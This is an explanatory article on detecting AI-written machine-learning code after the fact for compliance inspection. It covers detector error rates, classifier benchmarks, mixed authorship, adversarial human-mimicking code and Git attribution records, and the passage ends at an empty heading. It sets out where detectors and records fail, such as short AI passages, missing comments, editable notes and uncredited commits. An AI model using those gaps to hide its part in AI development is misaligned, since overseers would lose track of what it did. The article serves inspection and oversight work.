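# Detecting AI-written code and research papers in machine learning after the fact

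## What detection after the fact must prove, and how its errors are counted

Detection after the fact means trying to work out from a finished program or paper whether an AI system produced it. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test collection of about two million code samples, gives the usual reasons for wanting to know: academic integrity, plagiarism and software security. AI policy is now another reason.

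Suppose an inspector visits a company that trains AI models and collects a folder of code. The files load data, define a model, train it and log the results. The company's staff say they wrote all of the code, and the inspector has to judge whether an AI wrote it.

Several proposals would limit the use of AI to develop further AI, and such a limit needs somebody who can tell when a developer has crossed it. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes a planned US bill that would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist. In its *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), AI Safety Connect asks governments for an independently verified threshold for recursive self-improvement (RSI).

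Inspectors of roughly this sort already appear in the policy literature. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) starts from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with research restrictions. These include search warrants for files and computers, auditors stationed inside AI companies, and automated review of the companies' code. That review checks what the code does, such as whether it implements a new training algorithm. Determining who or what wrote the code is a separate and probably harder problem, because anyone can run a file to see what it does, but the file may contain no trace of its origin.

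### What "an AI wrote it" can mean

The phrase covers several claims, and good evidence for one of them can be no evidence at all for another.

The weakest claim an inspector can try to prove is that somebody used some AI. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, counting a file as AI-involved if a model generated or substantially modified any part of it, however small. Under a flat ban on AI assistance, that is all the inspector needs to show. Under most other rules it shows little, because it puts an engineer who wrote a whole training loop and let an assistant fill in one helper function in the same category as one who wrote nothing.

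Showing that a file is mostly AI-written requires evidence of how much of it a model wrote, which a detector's score doesn't measure. A score of 0.9 may reflect strong evidence about a single block, even if a model wrote far less than 90% of the lines.

Identifying the model is a separate task. Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, point out that an ordinary detector only classifies code as AI-written or not, so it cannot attribute code to a particular model. Attribution would matter under a rule that allowed some models and prohibited others, and one of Scher's mechanisms would restrict chips to running only approved models. Orel and colleagues test their detectors only on identifying the model's family, because they consider attribution to individual models increasingly impractical as the number of models grows. The detectors did badly even at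 identifying the family.

The claim most relevant to limits on AI-driven AI development is that an AI chose the experiment. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, a study of prose detectors, distinguish the source of a text's ideas from the source of its wording. The same distinction applies to code. A researcher may think up a change to the training method and have a model code it, or may type out an experiment that a model proposed. In the second case the code is human-written, and examining its style won't reveal where the idea came from. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, built versions of the prose detection task in which the answer depends on what the writer asked the AI for, or on whether an AI-written sentence carries a key idea. Existing detectors did worst on these versions, which is unsurprising because they use only surface features.

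Four kinds of evidence bear on these claims. A classifier is a program that labels an item as human-written or AI-written from its content. Stylometry infers who wrote something from measurable habits of style, such as naming and layout. A watermark is a hidden statistical or structural pattern placed in generated code so that a key holder can recognise it. An attribution record is any note a coding tool writes about an AI's part in the work, such as a "Co-authored-by" line in a project's history.

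Classifiers and stylometry need only the files. A watermark helps only if someone added one, and attribution records may be in a project history that wasn't supplied with the files.

### The measures

A detector can accuse a person or miss a machine, and researchers count the two mistakes separately. The false positive rate is the share of human-written items that the detector wrongly flags as AI-written. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of AI-written items that it correctly flags. *AEyeDE* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated text, gives the formulas:

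- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

FP is the number of human-written items the detector flags, and TN is the number it passes. TP is the number of AI-written items it flags, and FN is the number it passes. Each formula uses only one kind of item, so neither rate is enough to determine how much the inspector should trust a flag.

The inspector needs to know the precision, which is the share of flagged items that are AI-written. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of AI-written items among everything examined. The base rate depends on the items being examined, so testing the detector beforehand can't reveal it.

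Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but misses more AI work. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random AI-written item above a random human-written one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

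AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all human files. An inspector can only use strict thresholds, which flag few human files. A detector that scores 10% of human files above every AI file, and the other 90% below every AI file, has an AUROC of 0.90, which looks respectable. But at a threshold that flags 1% of human files, it catches no AI files, because every file above the threshold is human.

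Real detectors show milder versions of this. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, a classifier built on the code model UniXcoder had a higher average AUROC than a rival called DroidDetect (0.817 against 0.801), but caught fewer AI-involved files at a 1% false positive rate (27.3% against 36.1%). AUROC also understated how much comments mattered to Xu and colleagues' own detector. Leaving comments out of the scoring lowered its AUROC only from 0.837 to 0.802, but its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 47.1% to 21.4%.

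### One detector and 10,000 files

Suppose the inspector runs 10,000 files through a detector with a 50% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate, close to what Xu and colleagues' best version achieved on their own test set.

If 5% of the 10,000 files in a folder are AI-written, the folder holds 500 AI files and 9,500 human ones. A detector that flags half of the AI files (250) and 1% of the human files (95) has a precision of 250 out of 345, or about 72%. More than a quarter of its flags are therefore false, despite a false positive rate of only 1%.

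If 90% of the files are AI-written, the detector flags 4,500 of the 9,000 AI files and 10 of the 1,000 human ones, so its precision is 99.8%. But 4,500 of the 5,490 files it passes, about 82%, are also AI-written, so passing a file is weak evidence that a human wrote it. If nobody used AI, the detector still flags about 100 files, all wrongly.

| AI-written share of the folder | AI files flagged | Human files flagged | Precision | AI-written share of unflagged files |
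|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 250 | 95 | 72% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 50 | 98% | 34% |
| 90% | 4,500 | 10 | 99.8% | 82% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a file is AI-written by the true positive rate over the false positive rate, here 0.50/0.01, or 50. A pass multiplies them by the false negative rate over the true negative rate, here 0.50/0.99, or roughly a half. A pass is therefore weak evidence of human authorship, whatever share of the folder is AI-written. If the odds start at nine to one, a pass lowers them to about four and a half to one.

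The inspector doesn't know which row of the table applies. Under a ban that mostly works, AI-written files would be rare, and a single flag would be weak grounds for an accusation. At a developer whose engineers rely heavily on AI, flags would nearly always be right, but so would assuming that every file is AI-written. In the 90% folder, that assumption would be right nine times in ten without running any test. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research and development, perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement enters into force, which suggests that the rows near the bottom of the table will apply.

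A 1% false positive rate is also a fairly demanding assumption. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) reports recall of roughly 84% at a false positive rate of 10%. In the folder with 5% AI-written files, a detector with those rates would flag 420 files correctly and 950 falsely, a precision of about 31% despite the higher recall.

An average false alarm rate can hide large differences between programming languages. Xu and colleagues found that the rate in their worst language was roughly ten times their overall figure, so a single threshold wrongly flags people who write in less common languages more often. Checking the result with a second detector may not help, because detectors can make the same mistakes. Orel and colleagues found some human-written samples that every model they evaluated flagged as AI-written, apparently because the code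 was unlike the human-written code in the training data.

Many papers on code detection also report macro F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for the AI class and the F1 for the human class. Since it depends on precision, it changes with the mix of AI and human files in the test. In the example, the same detector scores about 0.79 on the 5% folder and about 0.49 on the 90% folder. Macro F1 figures from test sets with different mixes therefore can't be compared directly.

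### Mixed authorship

This arithmetic treats each file as either human or AI, but a lot of code has mixed authorship. This means that a file, a paper or a commit (one recorded change to a code repository) contains both human and AI work. In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) describe industry codebases as increasingly hybrid and criticize existing benchmarks because they tend to treat each snippet as wholly human or wholly AI. To build a more realistic test, they took human-written Python files and had models replace chosen segments, with targets ranging from 10% to 100% of the code.

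If a model wrote 60 lines of a 200-line training script, Xu and colleagues would give the script an AI ratio of 0.3 and count it as AI-involved. A rule aimed at files that are mostly AI-written would count it as human. If a detector flags the script, the flag is correct under the broader definition but a false positive under the narrower one. The choice of definition therefore changes both the detector's measured error rates and the base rate of the folder.

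Dycke and colleagues use τ for the minimum share of AI-produced tokens (words or word fragments) at which a text counts as AI. Researchers often leave this cut-off unstated. In two of the prose datasets that Dycke and colleagues examined, every document was labeled "AI" although some contained no AI tokens. They then varied τ between 0.1 and 0.5, a range they consider plausible for real policies, and re-scored a standard detector on the same texts. Its F1 changed by at least 0.07 on every dataset and by as much as 0.8 on one.

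Their own data also suggest that people writing naturally with an AI mix its wording with their own at a fine scale. They recorded 99 participants composing short texts, most of them with an AI assistant available in the editor. The finished texts averaged about 460 words and 23 switches between human and AI wording, or about one switch every twenty words. Code may well switch less often, but a single verdict on a whole file still omits which parts were written by AI.

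Rewriting makes it even harder to decide which text to label AI-written. Perrone and Romano's two strongest detectors flagged 91% and 94% of prose that came straight from a model, but only 31% and 15% of human prose that a model had reworded. If the rule prohibits AI wording, the detectors missed most of the violations in the reworded prose, but if it prohibits only AI ideas, they correctly left most of that prose unflagged.

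Adding a third label for hybrid work is of limited help, as Orel and colleagues' best model still labelled 58.1% of the hybrid code as fully AI-written. Judging smaller pieces can produce more false alarms. On human code written before AI assistance was widespread, Xu and colleagues' false alarm rates were an order of magnitude higher for blocks and lines than for whole files. A rule would therefore have to fix both the unit of judgement and the permitted AI share before an inspector's error rate could be calculated.

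## Classifiers that judge the code itself

An inspector who has only the code files can still run a classifier on them. Some classifiers use likelihood statistics, which measure how predictable the code is to an existing language model and require no labeled examples. Others are trained on files of known authorship. Xu and colleagues (October 2026) combined the two approaches. In their own test, the combination outperformed either approach alone but still missed about half of the AI-involved files.

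### Likelihood statistics

A language model splits code into tokens and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "for i in", a code model might give "range" a probability of 0.8 and a rare variable name a probability of 0.0001. A likelihood statistic combines these probabilities into one number for the whole file. The simplest version averages the log-probabilities of the tokens that actually appear. Log-rank instead uses each token's place in the model's list of candidates, ordered from most to least likely.

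All of these statistics assume that language models favor probable tokens, so that AI-written text is more predictable than human text. The trouble is that some subjects are more predictable than others, whoever writes about them. DetectGPT, a 2023 detector for prose, tried to get around this by comparing a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. If x is the passage and x′ an altered copy, the score is

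log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

A model's own output should sit near a local peak of its probability, so that almost any small change makes it less probable. Human text should show a smaller drop. DetectGPT tests for this by comparing a text with slightly altered copies. Fast-DetectGPT replaces the copies with a quicker calculation, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two models. DetectCodeGPT adapts DetectGPT's method to code by inserting spaces and line breaks instead of changing words, because machine-written code is more regular than human code in its spacing and line breaks.

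The assumption seems to fail on recent AI code. Xu and colleagues tested six of these statistics on files from models that included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The average AUROCs ranged from 0.475 to 0.518, where 0.5 is chance. At a 1% false positive rate, none of the six caught more than 0.9% of the AI-involved files, which is slightly worse than flagging files at random. On files written entirely by a model, all six scored below 0.5, which means the AI code was slightly less predictable than the human code. Reversing the scores didn't give a usable detector either. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to how they made the files, since the model worked from a written specification without access to the human original. Another possible reason is that the reference model's training data included the human files, which came from public repositories.

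The statistics do somewhat better on older collections. In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) tested several ready-made detectors on a large collection of code. Fast-DetectGPT performed best, but it flagged 16% of the human-written samples as AI-written. When Xu and colleagues ran their six statistics on the same collection at a 1% false positive rate, the best one detected 6.5% of the AI-involved code.

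### Trained classifiers

Most trained classifiers start from an encoder such as CodeBERT or UniXcoder. This is a neural network that has already processed large amounts of code and turns each new piece into a list of numbers. A final layer converts the list into ŷ, the estimated probability that an AI wrote the code. Training compares ŷ with the true label y (1 for AI, 0 for human) and adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

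−[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

For a human-written file, an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.11, while an estimate of 0.99 gives a loss of about 4.6. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest losses.

This procedure trains the network to use any difference between the human examples and the AI examples, whether or not it is a sign of authorship. For example, if the human files came from public projects with license headers and the AI files have none, the network can learn to treat a license header as proof of a human author.

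DroidDetect is one of the strongest detectors of this kind. It builds on ModernBERT, a general-purpose encoder, and has versions with 149 million and 396 million parameters. Its training data, DroidCollection, holds just over a million samples in seven programming languages, including AI code from 43 models. The human code covers programming contest solutions, general software, and research and data science.

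The human half of DroidCollection has no cut-off date, so some of it may be AI-written. To limit this, *Droid* trained a first version of the detector, dropped the 7% of human training samples that version was most uncertain about, and trained again. This slightly improved the scores, but it may also have removed some genuine but unusual human code, the kind a detector is most likely to flag wrongly.

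### Comparing two models token by token

Xu and colleagues start with a single code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and keep its weights fixed. They then train two small add-ons, called adapters, one on AI-written files and the other on human-written files. Neither adapter learns to classify anything. Each only learns to predict the next token in its own kind of code. The score of a token x at position t, given the tokens before it, is

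s = log p_AI(x_t | earlier tokens) − log p_human(x_t | earlier tokens)

A positive score means the token is more probable under the AI-side adapter. The file's score is the average of its tokens' scores.

Here is an invented example with three tokens, using natural logarithms:

| Token | p_AI | p_human | log p_AI | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "return" | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| "result" | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.20 | +1.10 |
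| an unusual dataset name | 0.001 | 0.002 | −6.91 | −0.69 |
| Average | | | −2.74 | +0.14 |

With the AI-side adapter alone, the dataset name accounts for most of the total because it is rare in anybody's code, although it is very weak evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Subtracting the human term cancels most of the effect of that rarity, and "result" becomes the token that counts most. Real detectors also use such names. In their AICD Bench tests, Orel and colleagues found that a simple word-based classifier associated "answer", "output" and "result" with AI, and "li", "nums" and "cur" with a person.

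Xu and colleagues tested parts of the score separately to see how much the subtraction matters. The AI-side adapter's likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.522, barely better than guessing. Subtracting the original model's log-probability raised it to 0.773, and subtracting the human adapter's instead, which gives the full ratio, raised it to 0.838. The difference was larger at a 1% false positive rate, where using the human adapter raised the share of AI-involved files caught from 18.9% to 47.1%. On its own, the human adapter's deviation from the original model was also close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.506. The human adapter helps by removing the part of the score that reflects how predictable the code is in general.

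They also trained an ordinary classifier from the same underlying model on the same files. It caught 30.5%, compared with 47.1% for the ratio, so the gain comes from the ratio and not from a better model or more data. The ratio also depends on the amount of training data, and caught only 27.9% with a tenth of the files.

An inspector can use the ratio to rank files and to apply a tested threshold, but not to state the odds that a particular engineer used AI. In theory, adding up log-ratios over a file gives the strength of the evidence for one author over the other. For practical use, Xu and colleagues set a cut-off at an average of 0.0116 per token, which about 1% of the human files in their development set exceeded. Over 1,000 tokens that adds up to 11.6, or odds of roughly 100,000 to one in favor of AI. Human files reach such scores far more often than those odds imply, partly because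 neighboring tokens are not independent pieces of evidence.

### Files that are partly human

Xu and colleagues had one model summarize a human-written file as a specification and another write a new file from it, so that the AI file would match the human one in purpose. They also had models rewrite, refactor and complete human-written files, and fill gaps in them. The test set has 11,773 AI-involved files of these kinds and 2,541 human-written ones.

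The table shows the share of files caught at a 1% false positive rate. DroidDetect and the token ratio were trained on the same files, each written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. The last column adds a small network that scores blocks of eight lines, using the neighboring blocks as context, and then averages the scores. That network was trained on a separate set of partly AI-written files and their human originals.

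| What the AI did | DroidDetect | Token ratio | Ratio with block scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the file from a specification | 67.6% | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| The same, with models absent from training | 64.0% | 80.1% | 82.6% |
| Rewrote a whole human file | 57.2% | 74.2% | 65.9% |
| Refactored a human file in place | 20.2% | 31.3% | 30.9% |
| Completed a file that a human began | 5.2% | 12.0% | 25.5% |
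| Filled gaps inside a human file | 2.5% | 5.7% | 11.2% |
| Average | 36.1% | 47.1% | 48.4% |

The best average, about 48%, is a plain average of six tests whose results range from 11% to 83%, so a different choice of tests would raise or lower it. The top rows are the better guide for a company whose engineers hand whole files to a coding agent. If they instead write most of the code themselves and accept suggestions as they type, the bottom rows are more relevant, and the detector would miss nearly all of the AI-written code.

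The detector in the second row did no worse on code from four models absent from its training data, so it isn't just memorizing patterns specific to particular models. However, those models worked from the same kind of specification, which may have made their output more alike than it would be in practice.

Part of the drop in the lower rows comes from averaging, because a few AI lines make little difference to the mean score of a long human file. Among the partly human files, the version with block scoring caught 11% of those in which AI wrote less than a fifth of the lines, and 48% of those in which it wrote at least four-fifths.

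Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though. Xu and colleagues told the program exactly which lines the AI had written and compared those lines with the same stretch of the human original. The AUROC was only 0.560 for files whose AI passages were typically four lines or shorter, and 0.888 for passages of 25 lines or more. So short AI passages are hard to recognize even when their location is known. A model that fills a gap has the surrounding human code as context and tends to copy its names and layout.

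The same limits appear on HybridCodeAuthorship, Patterson and colleagues' collection of mixed Python files, where the typical AI passage is two lines long. Without further training, the best version of Xu and colleagues' detector caught 19.1% of the AI-involved files at a 1% false positive rate. Its AUROC on single lines was 0.589.

### False alarms on older human code

A detector's measured false positive rate depends on the human code used to measure it. Xu and colleagues therefore ran their detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when AI assistance was not yet widespread. They kept the thresholds they had set for a 1% false positive rate on other data. The four versions of the detector flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of the files. This is a good result because false positive rates often rise when a detector is used on new material.

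The false alarm rate varied a lot by language. For Python, the main language of machine learning, it was between 0.13% and 0.39%. The simple token ratio flagged 1.42% of PHP files and 1.88% of Objective-C files. The version that scores blocks of 16 lines had low rates for both of those languages but flagged 2.21% of C files and 4.31% of Dart files. The Dart figure is rough because it rests on about 11 false alarms in only 255 files. Still, the versions had high rates on different languages, so an inspector would need to check the rate for the specific detector and language.

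The detector was much less reliable on parts of a file. It wrongly flagged 9.9% of eight-line blocks, 8.9% of 16-line blocks and 17.3% of single lines. At that rate, a 200-line script written by a human would have about 35 highlighted lines on average, so a highlighted line is weak evidence that AI wrote it. Xu and colleagues chose the line threshold to maximize F1, not to hold false alarms to 1%. A stricter threshold would flag fewer human lines but also catch fewer AI lines.

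Old code is also a limited guide to how people write now. An engineer who has worked with AI tools for years may have picked up some of their habits, which a detector could flag. Testing for this would require recent code that was certainly written by people, which is hard to find.

### Comments and layout

Much of the signal is in the comments. Leaving them out of the scoring more than halved the share of files that Xu and colleagues caught. The share fell from 47.1% to 6.4% when they scored only code tokens, and to 22.9% when they scored only comments, so comments were more useful for detection than code in this test.

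This makes some sense, because a program's syntax and libraries leave limited room for choice, while a comment can take almost any form. Kupfer, Hader and colleagues (2026) found that the general-purpose ModernBERT detected AI code better than encoders made specifically for code, which also fits the idea that much of the evidence is in ordinary language. An inspector would therefore find a sparsely commented training script much harder to judge than the headline figures suggest.

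The evidence on layout is more confusing. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on simple hand-made measurements, such as name length, the number of loops and the share of blank lines. It reached an AUROC of 0.995 on 100,000 test samples, and a classifier built on CodeBERT did no better, at 0.994. The most useful measurements were average indentation in spaces, average indentation in tabs and the share of blank lines.

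By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that a simple classifier that used only whitespace had an average AUROC of 0.60 on their test set and performed at chance on files where the AI had filled gaps.

Differences in method explain some of this gap. Nirob and colleagues measured more than whitespace, and their best classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Their logistic regression, the type of classifier that Xu and colleagues used, scored 0.953 in validation. But most of the gap probably comes from the data. Xu and colleagues compared each human file with AI files that did the same job. Nirob and colleagues used data from the *Droid* project, where the human and AI files are not paired. If the human files came from projects with their own indentation habits, a classifier could score very well by recognizing the projects.

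Xu and colleagues also removed the indentation and blank lines from their test files and changed nothing else. Their average AUROC fell only from 0.838 to 0.802, so the detector doesn't rely mainly on layout. But they report this loss only as AUROC, and as with the comments, it could be larger at the thresholds an inspector would use.

### Unfamiliar kinds of code

AICD Bench is the broadest test of how detectors perform on code unlike their training data. It has two million samples, written by people and 77 models in nine programming languages. For its main task, Orel and colleagues trained detectors on contest-style solutions in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and on research code and general-purpose software. The scores below are averages over all their detectors.

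| Test material | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Contest code, familiar language | 0.63 |
| Contest code, new language | 0.42 |
| Research and general code, familiar language | 0.20 |
| Research and general code, new language | 0.21 |

Changing the kind of code reduced the classifiers' performance more than changing the programming language did. When the kind of code was already new, changing the language as well made no further difference.

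A macro F1 of 0.20 is worse than guessing, which scored 0.46 over the whole test, and a detector can only score that low by repeating the same mistake. Most detectors seem to have labeled nearly all unfamiliar code as AI-written. Labeling every sample human scores 0.438, which implies that about 22% of the test samples are AI-written. With that mix, labeling every sample AI scores 0.180. Six of the nine classical classifiers (the ones that use hand-made features or word counts) scored exactly 0.180, and the averages on research and general code are close to that.

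The individual errors fit this reading. All the detectors flagged some of the same human samples, but no AI sample got past all of them. Orel and colleagues examined the wrongly flagged samples and found no consistent signs of AI style. Some were only a few lines long. Others were boilerplate, the standard code that programmers copy from project to project, which is also common in the training data of code models.

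They also measured which words pushed the detectors toward each answer. The detectors relied heavily on the standard templates of contest programming, and explanatory words and comment marks often made them mislabel new kinds of human-written code as AI-written. Contest solutions tend to be short and nearly free of comments, while research code often has long comments. A detector that has learned from contest code to associate explanation with AI would then mislabel human-written research code because it contains explanations.

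Of the detectors trained for this task, the best was a support vector machine, a simple classifier that here used only word frequencies. It scored 0.431, while the neural networks scored between 0.26 and 0.34. Orel and colleagues attribute its lead to naming habits, which carry over between programming languages. But labeling everything human would score very close to 0.431, so the classifier may just have labeled nearly everything human. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general chatbot model not trained for the task, scored higher, at 0.623 on a 5% sample, when its instructions listed typical signs of AI-written code.

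Later work shows that scores above 0.20 are possible. SemEval-2026 Task 13, a research competition, set a similar problem. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), the training data was contest code, over 90% of it Python, and the test added five languages as well as research and production code. CodeBERT scored 0.305 on the competition's test and 0.286 on AICD Bench, so the two tests seem about equally hard.

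In *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026) scored 0.789 by fine-tuning a large language model to answer with a single label. They kept the training short and gentle to avoid overfitting to the contest code. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Chauhan and Nur (2026) scored 0.845 with UniXcoder, using training methods meant to stop it from depending on particular words. This was still well below the 0.993 their system had scored on validation data.

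Part of the problem may be the threshold. Thenmozhi, Adithya and colleagues (2026) raised their score from 0.47 to 0.56 by recalibrating the detector's output, without retraining. A detector can rank unfamiliar files fairly well and still put nearly all of them on the wrong side of a threshold that suited the old ones. To correct the threshold, an inspector would need some code of known authorship from the same company, or a good estimate of how much of the folder is AI-written.

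Even a score of 0.845 may be too low to justify accusing someone. On a test with AICD Bench's mix of files, a detector that caught 85% of the AI files and wrongly flagged 10% of the human ones would score about 0.85.

### Hybrid and adversarial code

AICD Bench has a second test with four labels: human, AI, hybrid and adversarial. Hybrid code is human code that a model rewrote or completed. Adversarial code comes from models instructed or further trained to write like a person. The best detector, based on ModernBERT, had a macro F1 of 0.617.

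As the earlier figure for hybrid code suggested, the detector was bad at telling the kinds of AI involvement apart, but it was much better at detecting that AI was involved at all. It labeled only 2.2% of the hybrid samples and 7.3% of the adversarial samples as human. Counting any of the three AI labels as a detection, it caught at least 92% of each kind. However, it also gave one of those labels, usually hybrid, to 23.3% of the human samples, which is far too many false accusations for most purposes.

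These hybrid results look much better than those of Xu and colleagues, who caught few files with AI-filled gaps. Part of the difference comes from allowing far more false alarms, 23.3% compared with 1%. Many of AICD Bench's hybrid samples were also programs that a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, had rewritten throughout, so they kept far less human wording than files with AI-filled gaps.

Adversarial code is a serious problem for detectors that haven't trained on it. In the *Droid* tests, the commercial detector GPTZero caught 10% of it. Three older detectors, retrained on DroidCollection, caught between 51% and 67%. DroidDetect, whose training included adversarial examples, caught 92%, and its larger version wrongly flagged 2% of human samples. The test samples came from the same sources as the training examples, so the result shows only that a detector can learn to recognize a known kind of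 disguise, which is much easier than recognizing a new one.

### High scores on a benchmark's own data

Papers on code detection often report near-perfect results, usually on test data from the same collection as the training data. For example, the larger DroidDetect model had a weighted F1 of 0.994 on general software and 0.984 on contest code in DroidCollection. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each class in proportion to its size.

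*Droid* also trained versions of the smaller DroidDetect on one kind of code each. The version trained on contest code scored 0.983 on contest code and 0.496 on general software. The version trained on general software scored 0.993 on general software and 0.537 on contest code. All versions used the same network and training method, so the high scores depended on training with the same kind of code as the test.

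Xu and colleagues found the same thing when they tested their own detector on DroidCollection. Without further training, their best version caught 14.5% of the AI-involved samples at a 1% false positive rate. After training on part of the collection, it caught 94.0%. Further training helped much less on AICD Bench's main task. The two block-scoring versions then caught only about a fifth of the AI samples, because the training portion contains contest code and most of the difficulty comes from other kinds of code.

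Xu and colleagues think the jump from 14.5% to 94.0% came mostly from the detector learning how the collection was put together, rather than from seeing more examples of AI style. The human and AI samples in such a collection come from different sources and pass through different steps, each of which can leave traces. A random split puts the same traces in the training and test portions, so a detector that relies on them scores well. Those traces don't help with an inspector's folder, where the human and AI code went through the same editors, formatters and reviews.

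One example is ImBD, a detector they retrained, which learns from pairs of human and machine text. On AICD Bench's four-label data, it told the members of new pairs apart 94.8% of the time by its own training measure. But when they used it to rank files, its AUROC was 0.399, so it tended to rank human files as more AI-like than AI files.

The problem also affects the 48% figure, which comes from a collection that Xu and colleagues built using a small number of models and prompts. They also removed license headers and unused code from the AI-written code. They describe their numbers as an upper bound, not an estimate of performance in use.

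### Machine learning training code

None of these tests gives separate results for code that trains AI models. The closest is DroidCollection's research and data science category, which contains code from research paper repositories and some mathematical and data science code. It probably includes training scripts, but Orel, Paul and colleagues don't report how many. AICD Bench combines research code with general software in its results, and Xu and colleagues divide their human-written files by language, not purpose. The human-written code in all three collections comes from public sources, so none covers the private code of a large AI developer.

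Research code was the hardest category for DroidDetect, even after training on it. The larger version scored 0.932 on research code and at least 0.98 on the other two categories, while the smaller version scored 0.876 on research code. A version trained on research code alone scored only 0.726 on it. The *Droid* paper describes this code as loosely structured and full of comments about experiments and results, so it may vary more from author to author.

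Training scripts also contain a lot of boilerplate. The code for loading data, setting up an optimizer and saving checkpoints looks much the same in thousands of projects, and engineers often copy it from a library's documentation. AICD Bench's detectors wrongly flagged boilerplate, among other things, so false alarms could be more common on training code than on other Python. Xu and colleagues measured a low false positive rate on older Python files, which is a reason to doubt this, but their figure is an average over all kinds of Python code. Before relying on a detector, an inspector would have to measure its false positive rate on training code known to be human-written.

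## Attribution records that coding tools write into a project's history

An inspector who has a project's history as well as its files can look for attribution records, which may list the AI tool, the date and sometimes the exact lines the tool wrote. A genuine record is much better evidence than a detector's score. But coding tools often leave no record of AI work, and at least one popular code editor has credited an AI with human work.

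### What a commit stores

Most software teams keep their history in Git, a program that saves successive versions of a project as a chain of commits. Each commit contains a snapshot of the files, a pointer to the previous commit, the names and email addresses of the author and of whoever recorded the change, timestamps, and a message. Git computes the commit's identifier from all of this. Changing one word of an old message therefore changes that commit's identifier and those of all later commits, so anyone with an earlier copy of the history can tell that it was changed.

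The identifier doesn't show that the details were true when they were recorded. Git takes the author's name and email address from the computer's settings and doesn't check them. A coding agent running on an engineer's laptop will therefore commit under the engineer's name unless someone has set it up differently.

The commit message is also free text. By convention it can end with trailers, which are structured lines that anyone can type, such as "Co-authored-by" followed by a name and an email address. Programmers who worked in pairs used "Co-authored-by" to share credit before AI tools adopted it.

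### From the agent's edit to the repository

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to add gradient clipping to a training script, to limit the size of the updates. The agent reads the script, writes seven new lines and runs the tests, but Git has not recorded any of this yet.

What the history will show depends on the tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often makes the commit itself, with the engineer as author and a last line like this:

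`Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>`

According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, Copilot is the author of every commit made by its cloud-based coding agent, and the person who assigned the task is the co-author. Another trailer holds a permanent link to the session log, which a reviewer can use to find out why the agent made the change.

OpenAI's Codex can be identified mostly from its pull requests, which are proposals that colleagues can discuss on a hosting site such as GitHub before merging a set of commits. Codex typically works on a branch (a parallel version of the project) whose name starts with "codex/", and its pull requests often carry a "codex" label.

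The engineer may also read the seven lines, decide they are fine and commit them by hand. The history might then contain no sign of the agent.

Git AI, a free extension to Git, is meant to cover that case too. The agent reports to the extension each time it writes code. When someone commits, by any method, the extension saves a note that links each AI-written line to the agent, model and session that produced it. As Git AI describes it, the extension never tries to recognize AI code from its content. It also records which lines a person later overrode, and AI-written lines stay attributed to AI after an automatic formatter runs.

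Developers often reorder or combine commits before merging them, which gives the commits new identifiers. Git AI copies its notes to the new commits, although its documentation lists some gaps, including renamed files. Git stores these notes outside the commits, so changing a note doesn't change the commit's identifier. This makes notes easier to lose or alter unnoticed than trailers.

The records differ in how much they can prove and in where an inspector would have to look for them.

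| Record | Where it is kept | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author trailer | Commit message | A tool took part in this commit |
| Bot account as author | Commit's author field | An agent made this commit |
| Configuration or guidance file | Project files | Somebody set up an agent for this project |
| Branch name | Repository, often only until the merge | An agent worked on this set of changes |
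| Pull request label | Hosting site | An agent worked on this pull request |
| Session link | Commit message or pull request, with the log on the vendor's server | What the person asked for and what the agent did |
| Line-by-line note | Git notes, beside the commits | Which lines a named model wrote |

When an inspector receives a plain folder of code, the configuration and guidance files are the only records sure to be included. They are among the weakest evidence of AI use because a team can set up an agent and hardly use it.

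Line-by-line notes come closest to showing that a file is mostly AI-written, and they also identify the model, which ordinary classifiers can't do. Session logs are the only records in the table that give direct evidence of whether an AI chose the experiment. For example, the same commit could result from an engineer asking for gradient clipping or from an agent proposing it after the engineer asked for a more stable training run, and the log may show which happened.

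### A catalogue of traces

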